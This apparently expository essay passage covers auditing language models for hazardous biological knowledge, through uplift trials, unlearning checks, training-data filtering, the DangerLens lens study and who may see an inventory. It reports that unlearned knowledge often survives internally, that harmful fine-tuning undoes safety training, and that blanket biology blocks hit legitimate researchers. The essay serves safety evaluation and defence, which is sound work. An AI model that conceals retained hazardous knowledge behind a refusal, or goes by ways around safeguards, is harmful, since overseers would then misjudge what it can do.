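Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

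The trial also suggests why knowledge didn't lead to success. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

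These results shouldn't reassure anyone about current models. The strongest models available in the trial came out in August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable. Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, since its participants were beginners with four hours of training in using language models. The laboratory and materials were already in place, which made some things easier than they would be in reality.

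Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a count of attempts doesn't show how much the model would have helped, so it can't replace a trial.

### Checking whether removed knowledge is gone

Developers can try to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. Reading the model's internals is especially useful for checking whether unlearning worked, because the auditor knows which facts should be missing and can compare the model with its earlier version.

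Nathaniel Li and colleagues proposed an unlearning method along with WMDP. The method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, not far above guessing, while lowering its score on MMLU, the general exam, by only about one point. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped using it to answer.

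In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal looked for traces of deleted facts with a kind of logit lens. They edited ordinary facts out of models such as GPT-J, then collected a short list of likely answers from the intermediate layers. In up to 38% of cases, the list included the "deleted" answer. The later layers had stopped the model from writing the answer, but it could still be read from an earlier layer.

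Yihuai Hong and colleagues looked at the weights instead, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024). They searched two open models for MLP value vectors whose top tokens clearly described one concept, and confirmed that damaging such a vector harmed the model's answers about that concept. They then applied several unlearning methods. The models mostly stopped answering questions about the concepts, but the vectors hardly changed. This test works only for concepts that have a clear vector of their own, and the earlier evidence on value vectors suggests that many concepts lack one.

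Both studies used harmless facts and models that are now old, but later work supports their main finding. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues compared models' internal structure before and after unlearning. Models whose answers showed equally little knowledge could differ a great deal internally. Some kept most of their original structure and easily regained the lost abilities. Chen and colleagues' 2026 finding that safety training barely changed a model's toxic word pairs is consistent with these results.

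Removed knowledge can often return, so internal checks are a useful addition to test scores. If a lens lists the deleted answer, the removal has probably failed, but an empty list is much weaker evidence that it succeeded.

### Leaving hazards out of the training data

A developer can avoid this uncertainty by never teaching the model the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology (work that could be used to help or to harm) from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The models did badly on questions about the filtered subjects but showed no noticeable decline in other abilities.

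The models were also more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the missing knowledge as models protected by existing methods applied after training. One would expect this if unlearning mostly hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

Filtering requires the developer to decide in advance which subjects are hazardous, and any filter will let some documents through. A large model might also work out a missing fact from others it learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if the model can search for the same documents online. Filtering also removes some material that would be useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

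Filtering the training data also comes too late for a model that already exists. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Bruce Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which a developer applies unlearning to a model and then trains a new one to imitate its outputs. The new model learns what appears in those outputs but not what the old model suppresses, and the removal proved much harder to reverse than with unlearning alone. The method still takes a large share of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

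Filtering the training data helps an audit because it gives the auditor a reason to expect that a fact is absent without relying on a search of the model. If the training records are good, the auditor can check the filter and look for documents it missed. Searches of the data and of the model also fail in different ways, so together they give better evidence than either alone.

### Hazardous words behind a refusal

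In *DangerLens*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to see what a model represents while it refuses. They studied the 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen1.5, an older family of open models.

The researchers made two versions of each model. One received safety training on 1,000 prompts. The other was first trained to give harmful answers to those prompts and then received the same safety training. Both versions then refused nearly everything. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the versions gave harmful answers to less than half a percent of requests on average.

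The researchers then gave both versions 800 hazardous prompts in eight categories, including privacy abuse and economic crime. At four points in each answer, they recorded the lens's top 20 tokens at every layer. A language model judged whether each token named something concrete and relevant to the prompt. In a separate pass, it judged whether the token described a harmful goal or a means of reaching it, rather than a warning, a safeguard or something harmless. The judging model saw only the prompt, its category and the token, so it couldn't favour one version.

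The version with the harmful history had more goal and means words at all three sizes. The average gap was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.106 terms per list of 20, or about one extra term in every nine or ten lists. It was about 0.07 at the other two sizes. In some categories the version with the harmful history had fewer such words, such as computer crime and abuse aimed at particular groups in the largest model.

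Its size also depends heavily on the lens. The table shows the gap in one training run per model size.

| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each version | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

A difference in the same direction under most of these conditions is decent evidence that the two histories left different traces. But 0.106 doesn't measure the amount of hidden knowledge, since changing the lens can more than double it or make it disappear. The lists also come from each version's own answers, so part of the gap could reflect differences in how they word their refusals.

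Human annotators audited 700 prompt-token pairs. Two people judged 100 pairs and agreed on 94% of them, allowing for small differences. The annotators also confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. However, they checked only whether each token was relevant to its prompt. The main result depends on which tokens count as harmful goals or means, and the language model alone made that classification.

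It can be very hard to decide what a word listed by the lens indicates. In one case, the lens listed "phishing" while the model was refusing a request. The word could have been part of a plan for a scam, or it could have meant that the model had recognised one. A judge who sees only the prompt and the word has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

Yang and colleagues also gave both versions the same further training on harmful examples. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful history answered 45% of HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with 33% for the other version. By 800 examples, the difference had disappeared. So two models can have the same refusal rate on a test even though further training undoes the safety training of one more easily.

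DangerLens still falls far short of a full inventory of a model's dangerous knowledge. It starts from hazardous prompts, so someone has to think of each hazard first, and many of the words it lists may simply follow from the subject of the request. It also counts words rather than procedures, so a list containing "credentials" doesn't show whether the model knows how to steal them.

### One hazard in ten thousand entries

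Even this small study produced about 1.15 million list entries for one version of the 4-billion-parameter model. The main measure used 18 layers and four positions, which makes 72 lists of 20 tokens for each of the 800 prompts. A program would have to sort the entries, and its mistakes matter more when real hazards are rare.

Suppose an inventory has a million entries, of which 100 are hazardous. A program flags 90% of the hazardous entries and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

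| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All entries | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

share of alarms that are real = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

The program classifies 99% of the entries correctly, but more than 99% of the entries it flags are harmless. For half of the flagged entries to be dangerous, it could flag only about one in every 11,000 harmless entries.

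A second check on the flagged entries helps a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first program and its mistakes are unrelated, it keeps 81 of the 100 real hazards and about 100 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining entries are real hazards. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging every mention of a poison in a text on food safety. Each check also misses some real hazards, and together the two miss 19 of the 100.

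Accuracy figures from tests with many hazards don't carry over to a general inventory. In DangerLens, annotators confirmed 97% of explicit hazard terms, but those terms came from lists the model produced while responding to hazardous requests. The same words in a list drawn from ordinary text would much more often be harmless.

Filters on users' questions face the same problem, because nearly all questions about biology are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and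 toxicology, which still affects some legitimate researchers.

Sorting entries one at a time, however accurately, would miss facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. A million entries form about 500 billion pairs, and no program could usefully check them all, let alone larger combinations. It is easier to test whether a model can combine what it knows by giving it tasks.

### Finding a hazard and certifying its absence

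An auditor needs to confirm only one entry on the list to show that a model has dangerous knowledge, for example by having a specialist check the model's answers. Even an incomplete list with many errors can therefore be enough.

Showing that a model holds no hazards requires a method that would have found them. Suppose there is an even chance that a model holds a particular fact, and that an audit finds the fact 90% of the time if it is there and never reports it otherwise. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model holds the fact anyway is

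(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

For a single fact, that may be acceptable. But if the audit covers 100 such facts and finds none of them, about nine are probably still there. If the facts are independent of one another, the chance that the model holds none is less than one in 10,000:

(1 − 0.09)^100 ≈ 0.00008

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the auditor has a list of the 100 facts and knows the detection rate. In a real audit, the list may omit the most worrying facts, and nobody knows how often the method would find them. More sampling can't resolve this uncertainty, because the 3/n bound on an unseen answer's rate applies only to the prompts the auditor used.

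A developer could measure a detection rate by adding, say, 50 harmless invented facts to the pretraining data, written in the same technical style as real hazardous facts and appearing as rarely. Even if auditors found all 50, the method could miss up to about 6% of similar facts. The detection rate would apply only to facts like the planted ones, and results on planted secrets have varied greatly with the type of secret and how the model learned it.

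A developer can make narrower claims with more confidence than the claim that a model has no dangerous knowledge. It might say that it filtered certain documents out of the training data, that a particular group of experts could not obtain a workable plan, and that three methods of reading the model's internals found none of the facts on a confidential list. An outsider could check each of these statements. None of them establishes that the model has no dangerous knowledge, and establishing that may not be realistic for a model that has to be good at biology.

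### Who could see the inventory

An accurate inventory of a model's hazardous knowledge would itself be hazardous. It would gather scattered facts, perhaps already sorted and checked, and anyone who obtained it could read them without getting past the model's safeguards. It would also be much easier to copy than a large model's weights. A list of topics on which the safeguards fail could also help attackers, even without technical details.

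Researchers already withhold some of this material. WMDP leaves sensitive information out of its public questions. Yang and colleagues publish overall results but keep the full word lists and harmful answers under controlled access. They recommend access logs, rules on how long to keep the files, and institutional review. Anthropic redacted the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

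An audit is harder for outsiders to trust if only the developer can see the entries, because nobody else can tell whether "no serious hazards found" reflects a careful search. It would be reasonable to give the full list to a small safety team at the developer and to government evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside specialists who have passed a security check could see the entries in their own field, and the public could see the method, the error rates and the number of confirmed hazards.

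Developers already vet some users, as Anthropic does for access to Mythos, but permission to use a model isn't a good reason to give someone an inventory of what it knows. The developer can log a researcher's questions and withdraw access if something looks wrong, but it can't take back a copied file. Far fewer people should therefore be allowed to see the inventory than to use the model.

Controls on access can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse disclosed in the August risk report. A leaked inventory could do lasting damage in much less time.

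The safest option may be not to write the list down. A program could examine entries inside a secure system, delete the harmless ones immediately and keep only what reviewers need. But false alarms make it hard to keep the number of reviewers small. At five minutes each, the 10,089 flagged entries in the example would take one person about 840 hours, and that person would see all 90 real hazards. Ten reviewers could finish in about two weeks and would see an average of only nine hazards each, but ten people would have had access to dangerous material.
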